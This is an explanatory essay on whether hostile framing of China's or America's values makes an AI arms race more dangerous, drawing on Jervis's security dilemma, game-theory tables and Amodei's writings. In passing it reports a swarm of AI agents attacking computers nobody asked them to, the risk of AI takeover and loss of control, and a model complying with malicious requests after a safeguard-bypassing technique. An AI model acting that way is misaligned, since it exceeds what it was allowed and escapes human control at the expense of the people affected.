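# Does hostile framing of a rival state's values make an AI arms race more dangerous?

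## What adversarial framing is and how it could raise danger

Adversarial framing means describing a rival state's culture, values or aims as hostile or illegitimate. It is common in the politics of artificial intelligence (AI). American officials and companies cite the values of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) as a reason to build AI fast, and Chinese officials and state media describe American policy as an effort to hold China down. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 Transformer article critical of the practice, dates it in the United States to about 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030.

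Critics hold that hostile framing makes the competition more dangerous by raising the chance of war, careless development or failed agreements. Defenders answer that it describes a real danger that would exist whether or not anyone mentioned it. A third camp thinks both sides overestimate how much words matter, because companies and governments would chase profit and power whatever they said about the rival.

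### Capabilities, values and the race

In March 2025 OpenAI sent the US government its suggestions for a national AI plan. In the letter, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, wrote that the American lead over China was "not wide and is narrowing". This is a claim about capability, which anyone can roughly test by comparing models, chips and spending. Lehane compared some models himself, judging that R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was at best on par with several American ones.

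Lehane opens the same letter with a claim about values, that AI built on "democratic principles" should prevail over "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI". He adds a claim about aims, that the CCP was "determined to overtake us by 2030". The date matches China's 2017 plan. But Transformer describes the plan's goal as becoming a world leader, which allows for other leaders, while Lehane presents it as a move against one country.

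The "race" metaphor is a different kind of framing. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) begins, "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". The introduction names no rival state and attributes no values to anyone. China comes in later, for instance where the plan calls for tests of whether Chinese models repeat CCP talking points. But calling AI development a race assumes that everyone is running towards the same goal and that somebody wins.

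Describing AI development as a race doesn't specify what counts as winning. According to Transformer, officials under President Biden worried that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. They therefore restricted China's access to advanced chips. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology, and argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than on Chinese ones. Both administrations spoke of a race with China but drew opposite conclusions about selling it chips.

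Chinese sources also describe the US in hostile terms. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted Xin Qiang of Fudan University as saying that US AI policy was increasingly focused on containing China, at the expense of safety and long-term risks. It also quoted a Foreign Ministry spokesman who complained about "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Both statements criticize American aims rather than the American political system, whereas Lehane's contrast is about the Chinese system itself. One article and one letter are far too little to establish a general difference between the two countries' rhetoric.

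In practice, people mix these kinds of statement, sometimes within a sentence. Lehane wrote that DeepSeek's models more readily give instructions for identity fraud and intellectual property theft, and called this a reflection of the CCP's attitude to American intellectual property. A laboratory could check the claim about the models. But even if that claim is true, it doesn't by itself support the motive Lehane attributes to the CCP, because a company that had simply spent little on safety training would produce a similar model.

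### From words to danger

Adversarial framing raises danger only if three things happen, and any of them might not. First, the framing must raise officials' threat assessment, their judgement of how likely and how able a rival is to do harm. Second, the higher assessment must add pressure to move faster. Third, that pressure must lead to skipped precautions, a military crisis or refused agreements.

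The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that a government predisposed to see a particular state as an adversary will react more strongly and more quickly than one that thinks its surroundings are benign. But such predispositions are settled, and it is unclear whether hostile framing in a speech or lobbying letter can create one. Analysts may judge a rival by its capabilities alone, or may have made up their minds years earlier. They may also discount what they hear. Transformer reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", and that one official came to regard the claim as a sales pitch.

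An arms build-up may also lead to hostile framing, rather than the other way round. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, noted that leaders sometimes develop perceptions that fit actions they have already taken. A government that committed to a build-up for other reasons could adopt hostile language afterwards, and an observer would see the two together even though the framing had not caused the build-up.

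Fear of a rival also does not automatically produce haste. Jervis recounts how American advisers argued over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough that even a Soviet lead would not endanger it, while advocates thought catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Soviets got the weapon first. The two sides disagreed about how dangerous it would be to lose the lead, so someone could hold the darkest view of Moscow and still oppose the programme.

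In September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development. By Chen's account, he wanted democratic countries to slow down only as far as they could while keeping their lead over China. Here a hostile view of the rival limits the slowdown but does not rule it out, and how much these countries can slow down depends on the size of their lead, which is a question of capability. That same weekend, President Trump was asked whether the industry should slow down or face tighter rules, and he replied that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way. Fear of a rival can also motivate measures other than faster development, such as guarding models against theft or limiting chip exports.

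If the pressure for speed is real, developers or regulators might skip precautions. Chatham House, a London policy institute, warned that a race-like posture could lead states to sidestep ethical principles when they judge an advantage urgent enough. This is a plausible conjecture about incentives, not an observed case. Pressure for speed would not have this effect if precautions take little time, if the law binds all competitors equally, or if unreliable systems lose customers and battles. The White House included research on AI interpretability, control and robustness in the same plan that opens with the race, so a government can at least propose safety work while talking of racing.

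More would have to happen for hostile framing to lead to a military crisis. Jervis described the conditions in which a government is most tempted to strike: it believes it can win now, expects its military position to get worse, and sees little chance of a diplomatic settlement. In an AI race, the state most likely to be in this position is the one that is behind, if its leaders come to believe that their rival is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Hostile framing would affect how likely they think a settlement is and how bad they expect life under the winner to be. The danger is smaller if leads turn out to be short or indecisive, or if both sides can still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Jervis found it hard to see how a nuclear war could start while both sides know how destructive it would be, although he thought that leaders who had come to believe war was inevitable might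 strike first to limit the damage.

Distrust alone can lead states to refuse agreements, even without pressure for speed. One way hostile framing could contribute is through the rival's domestic politics. Transformer reports that at a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, just as the White House released its plan, a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails. This is a single secondhand remark, but it describes a specific mechanism, in which American wording weakens Chinese advocates of caution. Verification could keep distrust from preventing agreement. Jervis argued that if each side will cooperate provided the other does, inspection can supply some of the confidence that trust does not, and so can splitting one large bargain into many small ones, because cheating then gains little at each step.

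### The security dilemma

An older problem, the security dilemma, lies behind much of this. It arises when steps one state takes to protect itself make another less secure and prompt it to respond. In Jervis's example, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade and colonies, whatever Britain intended.

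He explained the logic with Rousseau's stag hunt. Hunters who all stay at their posts catch a stag, the outcome everyone likes best. A hunter who runs off after a rabbit gets a small meal and ruins the hunt for the others. Each hunter therefore ranks the outcomes in the same order:

1. everyone cooperates (in arms terms, mutual restraint);
2. he defects while the others stay (he is armed and they are not);
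3. everyone defects (an arms race);
4. he stays while another defects (he is disarmed and the other is armed).

Nobody gains by betraying a hunt that would have succeeded, and still the hunt fails if the hunters doubt one another.

An example with illustrative scores shows how much doubt it takes to make defecting the better choice. Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 4 points, exploiting the other side 3, mutual defection 2 and being exploited 1. If the other side cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average and defecting is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so cooperating is better when *p* is above one half. If being exploited is worth −5 points instead of 1, cooperating is better only when *p* is above seven eighths.

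Adversarial framing could lower *p* by persuading leaders that the rival will cheat, and lower the score for being exploited by making the rival's values seem alien. Jervis argued that losing out to a state with alien values is worse than losing out to one with a compatible ideology, and that extreme differences in values therefore make conflict worse. The framing may still be accurate, and if the rival would cheat and its victory would be that bad, demanding seven-eighths confidence is prudent.

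Leaders who do not recognise the security dilemma tend to deepen it. At the 1949 Senate hearings on the NATO treaty, Secretary of State Dean Acheson suggested that any nation claiming the treaty was aimed at it should recall the biblical line that the guilty flee when nobody pursues them. By that reasoning, the other side's alarm proves its guilt. Jervis quoted the exchange as a failure of empathy.

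### Two readings of one computing cluster

In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis set out two opposed accounts of how such situations end in war, which are summarised in MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching notes, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*. In the spiral model, conflict grows when states that mainly want security mistake each other for aggressors. One side applies pressure, expecting better behaviour, but the other gets frightened or angry and becomes more belligerent, so the first concludes that it had not pressed hard enough. In the deterrence model, conflict comes when nobody recognises and opposes an aggressor in time. One side makes concessions, expecting better behaviour, but the aggressor infers weakness and demands more. When the conceding side finally stands firm, the aggressor does not believe it.

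Imagine that China announces a very large new computing cluster for training AI, and that officials in Washington have to decide what it means. (An official in Beijing looking at an American cluster faces the same choice.)

| | Spiral model | Deterrence model |
|---|---|---|
| Why China built it | It fears falling behind, perhaps because of American chip controls | It wants a lead with which to coerce others |
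| If Washington builds a bigger one | Beijing sees its fears confirmed and builds again | Beijing sees resolve and grows more careful |
| If Washington holds back | Beijing feels safer and the build-up may slow | Beijing sees weakness and pushes further |
| Sensible policy | Reassurance, and an offer of mutual limits | Firmness, and a matching build-up |

Both columns describe the same cluster. Its chips and power supply show what China could do with it, but not why the leadership wants it. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, made the general point that hostile acts can come from hope of gain or fear of loss, and that behaviour alone rarely shows which. Offering verified limits on both sides would partly test the motive, since a government that mainly wants security should welcome them. But such a government might also refuse for fear of looking weak, and an aggressor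 might accept to gain time.

Jervis called the quarrel between supporters of the spiral and deterrence models a dispute about states' intentions more than a contest between theories. A speaker who uses adversarial framing, calling the rival's aims hostile, is in effect claiming that the deterrence model applies. Acting on that claim may start a spiral if it is false, but if it is true, trying to reassure the rival is the more dangerous course. British leaders in the 1930s were alert to the security dilemma, partly because of how they understood the First World War, and so they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances.

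The risk of a concession depends on more than the other side's intentions. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, concessions are also riskier when the other side is strong and when the thing conceded adds to its power to take more. Advanced chips seem likely to add to that power.

A visible spiral does not prove the spiral model right either. Tension between the United States and Japan rose throughout the 1930s as each responded to the other's threats, but Jervis thought this mostly revealed an existing conflict of goals, since Japan would not give up dominating China and the United States would not accept it. In other cases, both sides would settle for security but cannot get it because of technology, shifting power or how much safety each demands. Jervis called this a "deep" security dilemma, and one version of it treats the Cold War as a clash between social systems that could not coexist indefinitely.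 Milder language would have changed little in such a contest.

### Effect, accuracy and harm

Whether hostile framing has an effect is a separate question from whether it is accurate. Measuring the effect means comparing people or governments that heard a hostile description with others that did not, and following the difference from threat assessment to conduct. Evidence about its accuracy comes from what the rival's leaders do, write and say to each other in private. A hostile description can push two governments into building AI faster than they can build it safely even if it is true, and a false one does no harm if nobody with power acts on it.

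Whether hostile framing is harmful on balance depends on both answers and on what would have happened without it. The harm from a needless spiral has to be weighed against the harm from failing to warn of a real threat, which can be large. Jervis judged that if Britain and France had understood Hitler, they would have fought much earlier, while the balance of forces still favoured them.

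## The case that hostile framing makes the race more dangerous

Concern about the language of AI competition predates ChatGPT. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) assessed the risks of both a race narrative and an actual race. These included cutting corners on safety and governance, and a greater chance of conflict. They thought the narrative had some basis, since research groups in industry were competing for a limited pool of talent and China had announced that it wanted to lead.

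Race rhetoric can do damage even if nobody is racing. Transformer recounts that in 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the US Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors. A senator who believed him might have dropped a privacy rule to win a race that did not exist. Worse, the rhetoric could start a real race, with all its dangers.

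In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes the belief that China is racing the United States to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and intends to use it to gain lasting dominance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his conclusion that actors associated with the US have "almost entirely constructed and promoted" this story. He considers the story dangerous partly because it could come true. If leaders in both countries come to believe that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate the other, each has a new reason to hurry.

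The belief that AGI would give a rival a decisive strategic advantage can cause harm even if no such advantage is possible. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists preventive war among the risks. A state's incentive to start such a war comes from what it believes AGI would do for its rival. A missile strike on a data centre would be just as likely to start a wider war if the feared advantage later turned out to be imaginary.

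### Four premises

These critics mostly attack the race narrative, and the rival's hostile values are only one ingredient of it. *Yellow Techno-Peril*, an article that draws on Asian American studies, argues that the narrative is deeply racialised and that earlier critics paid this little attention. The case against adversarial framing in particular needs four premises:

1. The rival's values are hostile, so its victory would be intolerable.
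2. Avoiding an intolerable loss justifies large risks.
3. The rival sees the other side taking those risks and responds in kind.
4. Each response looks like proof that the rival was hostile all along.

The critics attribute the first two premises to people who favour racing and do not endorse them. The argument works as long as enough powerful people believe them. Whether hostile descriptions lead officials to believe them is an empirical question, and the third and fourth premises are also empirical. Whether a loss really is intolerable, and what risks it would justify, are partly moral questions.

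### From hostile values to large risks

*Counter considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the reasoning behind the first premise: if the United States wants the future to fit its values, it must build sufficiently powerful AI before China does. The investor Marc Andreessen went further and called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". If adversarial framing has this effect, officials who hear a rival's values described as hostile should rate its victory as worse than officials who hear only about its chips and models do.

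But a government may find defeat intolerable even without hostile framing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that any opposing state with a decisive strategic advantage would be a grave threat to national security, even if it did not go on to entrench totalitarian rule. Officials who believe such an advantage is possible could therefore fear defeat enough to start a race, whatever they think of the rival's values. Hostile language would only add to that fear.

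To support the second premise, Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who compare attitudes in the AI race to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who think this way might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

As a hypothetical example, suppose racing cuts the chance of a rival's victory from 50% to 20% but raises the chance that humans lose control of AI from 2% to 12%, and that loss of control counts as 100 points of harm. A leader who rates the rival's victory at 10 points of harm would avoid 3 points of expected harm by racing but add 10. A leader who rates it at 100 would avoid 30 and add the same 10. They agree on every probability, but only the second would race. The break-even rating is about 33 points. If the second premise is right, the people who most dread the rival's victory will accept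 the most danger at the same odds. *Safety Not Guaranteed* presents a formal model in which a state close behind a highly adversarial competitor is similarly willing to cut corners.

Racing can be unwise even for a state that dreads its rival's victory. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, a common reason for racing, and argue that this also makes a race extremely dangerous. They argue that a race would give great powers a reason to fight, increase the risk of losing control of the technology, and undermine liberal democracy, which many advocates of racing want to protect.

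### Why racing might make the rival race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give two reasons to expect the response in the third premise. A country that races may convince its opponent that racing is the only way to avoid domination. It may also lead the opponent to conclude, falsely, that mutual restraint is impossible.

They present the choice as a payoff table, first as advocates of racing see it and then with their own corrections. Each number below is the payoff to one's own side.

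| Outcome | Advocates' view | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side races | 3 | 3 |
| Only one's own side races | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

The advocates' numbers form a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the rival does, yet both would prefer that neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of a mutual race because they think it raises several catastrophic risks, including nuclear instability and a takeover by AI with goals its makers did not intend. They also lower the value of racing alone because a lead may not bring dominance if competitors stay close behind, steal the leading model or sabotage the data centres.

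After these corrections, racing alone scores the same as mutual restraint, and if the rival races, joining in still scores 1 instead of 0. On these numbers, a country therefore has a reason to hold back only if doing so makes the rival less likely to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that it does, and they take no position on what a country should do if its opponent is certain to race.

The table also shows how strong this influence would have to be. Suppose the rival has a 20% chance of racing if one's own side holds back. Restraint is then better if racing would raise that chance above 30% on the corrected numbers, or above 80% on the advocates' numbers. If the rival has more than a two-thirds chance of racing anyway, racing scores better even on the corrected numbers, however the rival reacts. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the numbers beyond their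 order, so the exact thresholds mean little. Still, two people who agree about all the dangers of a race could disagree about whether to join it because they make different guesses about how Beijing would react.

All of this concerns racing itself, not the talk that may lead to it. Hostile framing matters only if Beijing reacts to what Americans say about China or to what they do because they believe it. If that is happening, we would expect Chinese leaders to cite American hostility when they justify bigger or more secret projects, and we would expect those projects to come after American moves.

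The critics' own account of China complicates their case. In The Wire China in 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke reported that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent, and that there was no sign of a major state project to build it. Rendall and colleagues likewise find that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, though they think it may feel compelled to if the race narrative takes hold. These findings support Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that the American picture of a race is a fiction. But Americans have been talking about a race with China since about 2017, so the findings also mean that years of such talk have not yet produced the response the critics predict.

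The critics can reasonably answer that Chinese leaders who doubt that AGI is near have little reason to fear losing a race to it. Key American officials, according to Transformer, became increasingly worried about AGI only after ChatGPT was released in late 2022. But if so, China would join a race only if its leaders changed their minds about the technology, and a sufficiently impressive American model could persuade them without any hostile framing.

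### How responses confirm the picture

In January 2025 DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day that President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, treated this one company's product as evidence about a contest between nations. He said R1 showed that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to revoke the order.

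Chinese caution can also be read as hostile. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI regulation at an event with two Chinese scientists. Doug Kelly, who runs the American Edge Project, an advocacy group with funding from Meta, responded that Chinese propaganda was trying to persuade Americans to stop building data centres and that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into it". If Americans take both Chinese progress and Chinese support for restraint as signs of hostility, it is hard to see what China could do to seem less hostile.

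The fourth premise predicts that people who already see the rival as hostile will commonly take ambiguous acts as threats and friendly ones as tricks. If they usually relaxed when the news was reassuring, the premise would be wrong. Two anecdotes are not enough to settle this, especially since both come from a Transformer article in which one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors criticizes the race narrative. The article also contains a counterexample. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard. Soon afterwards, the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading them.

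### What a race would put at risk

Rendall and colleagues name three dangers in a race to superintelligence: losing the race, starting a war and losing control of the AI. The danger of losing should worry even someone who cares only about American power, because the United States may provoke a race and then lose it.

A race could make war more likely by leaving less time for decisions in a crisis and by making the balance of power harder to judge. Analysts can't count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so both sides might go to war expecting to win. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a race would lead to a deliberate attack to stop a rival's AI programme, because China and the United States both have nuclear weapons and leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a race could worsen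 the dispute over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

If leaders' disbelief in superintelligence makes such an attack less likely, then convincing them that superintelligence would be decisive makes one more likely. The race narrative could therefore raise the risk of an attack, but so could warnings from people who want to slow AI down.

The third danger, which earlier arms races did not pose, is that a race would leave less time for research on alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. It would also draw people and money away from that research, encourage secrecy and make it harder for American and Chinese scientists to work together on safety.

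Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite lesson in 2024, arguing that a healthy American lead would leave room to slow down at the critical moment and get safety right. Rendall and colleagues reply that his plan works only if China does not strike first and Washington wants to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. A different administration might use the lead as Aschenbrenner hoped, but a growing American lead could alarm Beijing under any president.

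### Self-fulfilling and true

The main objection to this case is that a hostile view of China can provoke behavior that reinforces it and still be true. China's leaders might respond to American hostility and also intend to dominate if they get the chance. People with something to sell are sometimes right, so the objection isn't much weakened by Rendall and colleagues' point that much of the lobbying comes from the tech industry and resembles past cases in which interested groups exaggerated foreign threats.

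One reply to the hostile framing is that China is not racing to AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue this in The Wire China, though they accept that competition and rivalry are inevitable for now. If they are right, anyone who cites a Chinese AGI race as a reason to hurry is mistaken. But their argument is about China's conduct, and a government that currently wants AI for its factories could still use a decisive strategic advantage to coerce others if it gained one.

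Contributors to a set of Cambridge essays think the framing's power comes less from its accuracy than from its ability to become self-fulfilling, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. Verity Harding, who directs the project behind the essays, warned that leaders who believe they are in a life-or-death race "will react accordingly". That may be so, but it shows only that the framing has a downside, which may be worth accepting if the danger is real.

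The best reply is that racing is a bad response even if the hostile framing is accurate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant for much of their argument that defeat by an authoritarian state could be disastrous. They still prefer agreements with inspections and severe penalties, because these do not require anyone to trust the rival's intentions. They leave open how likely such agreements are.

A hawk could accept the reply without thinking well of Beijing, which weakens it as a case against adversarial framing. Someone could call the CCP hostile in every speech and still negotiate inspections. The framing is harmful here only if it makes such agreements harder to reach. Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the race narrative does this by creating mistrust, but how much hostile words affect negotiations is another empirical question.

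The feedback loop makes a rival's build-up weaker evidence for the hostile picture. Suppose that after a large American build-up, a China bent on domination would have a 90% chance of building a huge computing cluster, and a merely frightened China would have an 80% chance. Someone who thought the two equally likely before seeing the cluster should then put the probability that China is bent on domination at only about 53%. The hostile picture could still be right, but both its defenders and critics who say China is merely frightened need evidence that one motive would explain much better than the other.

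## The case that the rival's values are a real danger

People who defend the hostile picture can base their case on what China's government already does with AI, without guessing why it built a particular computing cluster. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites Xinjiang, where state security agencies combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications. It adds that Chinese exports of this technology have helped autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent. The defenders infer that a government that uses weak AI this way will use strong AI the same way, and that the result may be irreversible.

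### How AI could make repression permanent

In January 2026 Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that today's autocracies are limited by their need for people to carry out orders, because most people will only go so far in treating others inhumanely. AI could remove that limit. It could read every message and list everyone who disagrees with the government, influence people's opinions over years through personal assistants, and send drones to follow dissenters. Dictatorships often fall when soldiers and police stop obeying them, and a regime with these tools would need few soldiers or police.

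Amodei thinks the same tools could be used for conquest. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", perhaps 50 million minds, each more capable than any Nobel laureate. If one state's armed forces controlled it and no other state had anything comparable, he expects the others would be as helpless as mice at war with humans. Defences such as counter-drones would need AI of similar quality. Because each generation of AI helps build the next, the leader might gain a permanent lead.

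Amodei isn't confident that nuclear weapons would prevent such a takeover, since powerful AI might find hidden submarines or attack the satellites that detect launches. If the takeover relied on surveillance and propaganda, there might also never be a clear moment to retaliate. He concedes that all of this may be infeasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to count on that.

There is much better evidence for repression at home than for conquest. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would cover, how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, and why factories, energy and alliances would stop mattering.

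Even a short lead in AI could help an attacker, as Mythos Preview suggests. Anthropic released this model to selected partners in April 2026, and the makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix almost 20 times their usual monthly number of security bugs. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the CCP could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone fixed the vulnerabilities. A wave of such break-ins would still fall far short of world domination. Anthropic also notes that the Chinese military uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. But Anthropic supplies AI to the American military, so a state's military use of AI doesn't show whether it is an aggressor or is preparing to defend itself.

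Repression inside China is a weaker reason to build AI fast than it first appears. Amodei thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome in China, and that even a balance of power between states could leave each autocracy free to repress its own people. An American lead would not by itself help anyone in Xinjiang. Denying Beijing chips might help, and so might pressure from a coalition of democracies, which Amodei hopes will be strong enough to limit the abuses.

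### Values or power

Some official warnings about losing to China have little to do with its values, and officials could use the same words about losing to France. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins". The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* quotes Treasury Secretary Bessent as saying of a Chinese lead, "Nothing else would matter".

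Amodei thinks it matters who the rival is. He worries most about the CCP, because China combines skill in AI with an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state, though he says he has no animus toward the country. He ranks democracies with advanced AI second, autocracies that only host large data centres third, and AI companies, including his own, fourth. His main fear is unchecked power, and that fear isn't specific to Chinese culture.

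This makes Amodei's case depend on democracies keeping their checks on power. If courts and legislatures stopped restraining an American president, an American lead would become dangerous for the same reasons as a Chinese one. Amodei accepts this and notes that some democracies' safeguards are already eroding. He calls mass domestic surveillance and propaganda illegitimate for any government.

Amodei's dispute with people who would sell chips to China suggests a reason to discuss a rival's values in public. An official who never hears what the buyer might do with the chips will see only the lost revenue from blocking the sale. David Sacks's view that Chinese AI should run on American chips is reasonable if China is mainly a commercial competitor. Amodei, however, compares such sales to arming North Korea with nuclear weapons and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. Trusting a rival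 can also be dangerous, as when the Soviet Union kept a secret biological weapons programme after signing a treaty against such weapons.

Still, a government can block chip sales without condemning a rival's values. Biden's officials blocked them largely because they feared the rival would gain a decisive strategic advantage. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to the Straits Times, Falcucci grants that Amodei's assessment of China may be right and asks how much emphasis on the threat is useful. That seems the better question, since officials need an accurate account of what the CCP does with AI, but not in every speech about safety.

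### The entente and the buffer

Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* set out an "entente" strategy, in which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in powerful AI by building fast, securing its supply chain and keeping chips from adversaries. The coalition would use the lead for military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that joined. Eventually even the adversaries would do better by accepting the offer than by competing. The physicist Max Tegmark notes that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, uses the same name for the strategy.

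Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) argues that superintelligence would bring decisive military power, and that a dictator who had it could rule through machines that never disobey. It also argues that whether the American lead is two years or two months matters greatly for safety. Aschenbrenner therefore gives much of his attention to security at AI companies, because a spy who copies a finished model can erase a lead overnight.

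Like critics of racing, people who make the safety argument worry that a close race pushes companies and governments to neglect precautions. Anthropic concludes that a large lead would relieve this pressure. In January Amodei described the lead as a "buffer" that democracies could "spend" on building AI more carefully. He wrote that China is several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity, so denying it chips and chipmaking equipment would create the buffer.

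Anthropic's second safety argument is that Chinese companies take fewer precautions. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results. An American government testing centre found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. If the difference lasts, these figures are a reason to prefer that the more careful companies lead, but like Lehane's complaints about DeepSeek, they are weak evidence about the CCP's values.

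In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* combined the warning about autocracies with a call for slower progress. In January he had called it "fundamentally untenable" to stop AI or even slow it substantially, because authoritarian countries would keep going. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers nobody had asked them to attack. He now proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, limits agreed among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

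He came to favor slower AI development because he now thought AI itself more dangerous, but his view of China did not change. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he backed chip controls and stronger protection against the theft of models. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that he wrote in a sequel in November that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

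### Spending a twelve-month lead

Suppose Chinese companies need 12 months to match today's best American models. If American companies hold their models at that level for 4 months of testing, and the Chinese companies keep up their pace, the American lead falls from 12 months to 8. Slowing development instead of pausing it would reduce the lead just as much if it delayed a given capability by the same 4 months.

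Suppose also that Washington won't let the lead fall below 3 months, which leaves 9 months for testing. If the laggard closes half the gap before testing starts, perhaps by stealing a model, the lead is 6 months and only 3 months remain for testing. The lead has halved, but the time for testing has fallen by two-thirds because the 3-month minimum stays the same. If nobody in Washington noticed the theft and the companies tested for the full 9 months, they would finish 3 months behind.

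If instead the laggard closes half the gap after 4 months of testing, the lead drops from 8 months to 4. That is still above the reserve, and the testing is already done. On these numbers, it is better to use the lead for testing early, before it shrinks. But Amodei also thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. A developer that waits for models worth studying may lose its lead before they arrive.

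The actual American lead may be too short for the extra safety work Amodei wants. He wrote in September that "even an extra year or two" for this work could greatly reduce the risk. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he said in November that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. To delay for a year and still be 3 months ahead, they would need a 15-month lead, and a two-year delay would require 27 months. Anthropic hopes that tighter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which could cover a one-year delay but not a two-year one.

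The United States would keep more of its lead during a pause if China slowed too. If chip controls halved the speed of Chinese progress, Chinese companies would need 24 months to match today's American models, and a year's delay would still leave a 12-month lead. Chinese companies might also slow without further controls. Anthropic says that they keep up partly through distillation, training their models on the outputs of American ones. If so, an American pause would give them less to copy, and would reduce the lead by less than the example implies.

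### Would anyone spend it?

The United States may have a lead over China, but no single company can safely use it to slow down. A company that pauses first loses ground to its American competitors, which by Amodei's account are rarely more than a few months apart. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had still put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The delay of at least six weeks is a real sacrifice, but far shorter than a year.

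He proposes legislation that would bind every company and require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build its successor. Congress has not passed it, and Trump has opposed slowing down, so only small voluntary steps so far support the promise that a lead will improve safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the plan and agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. But he objects that Anthropic leads others to race by racing to superintelligence.

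The laggard in an AI race may also gamble. The New Indian Express describes a formal model in which, under some conditions, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. In the model, the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to fear a catastrophe more, but getting fewer chips doesn't stop it. By the newspaper's count, Amodei's September essay gave three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing data on AI incidents with Beijing. Anthropic replies that safety talks are most likely to succeed when the American lead is large. That could be true if the rival sees no hope of catching up, but a rival that still sees a chance might prefer to try.

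Amodei's reasoning suggests why Beijing might take the chance. If Americans can't rely on nuclear weapons to protect them from a Chinese country of geniuses, Chinese leaders can't rely on theirs against an American one. He also wants democracies to help their intelligence services "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". A CCP official who read that would have good reason to think that losing the race could end the party's rule. Chinese state media have already called his September proposal an attempt to keep an American monopoly. A small lead is also dangerous, though, because both sides have reason to gamble in a close race.

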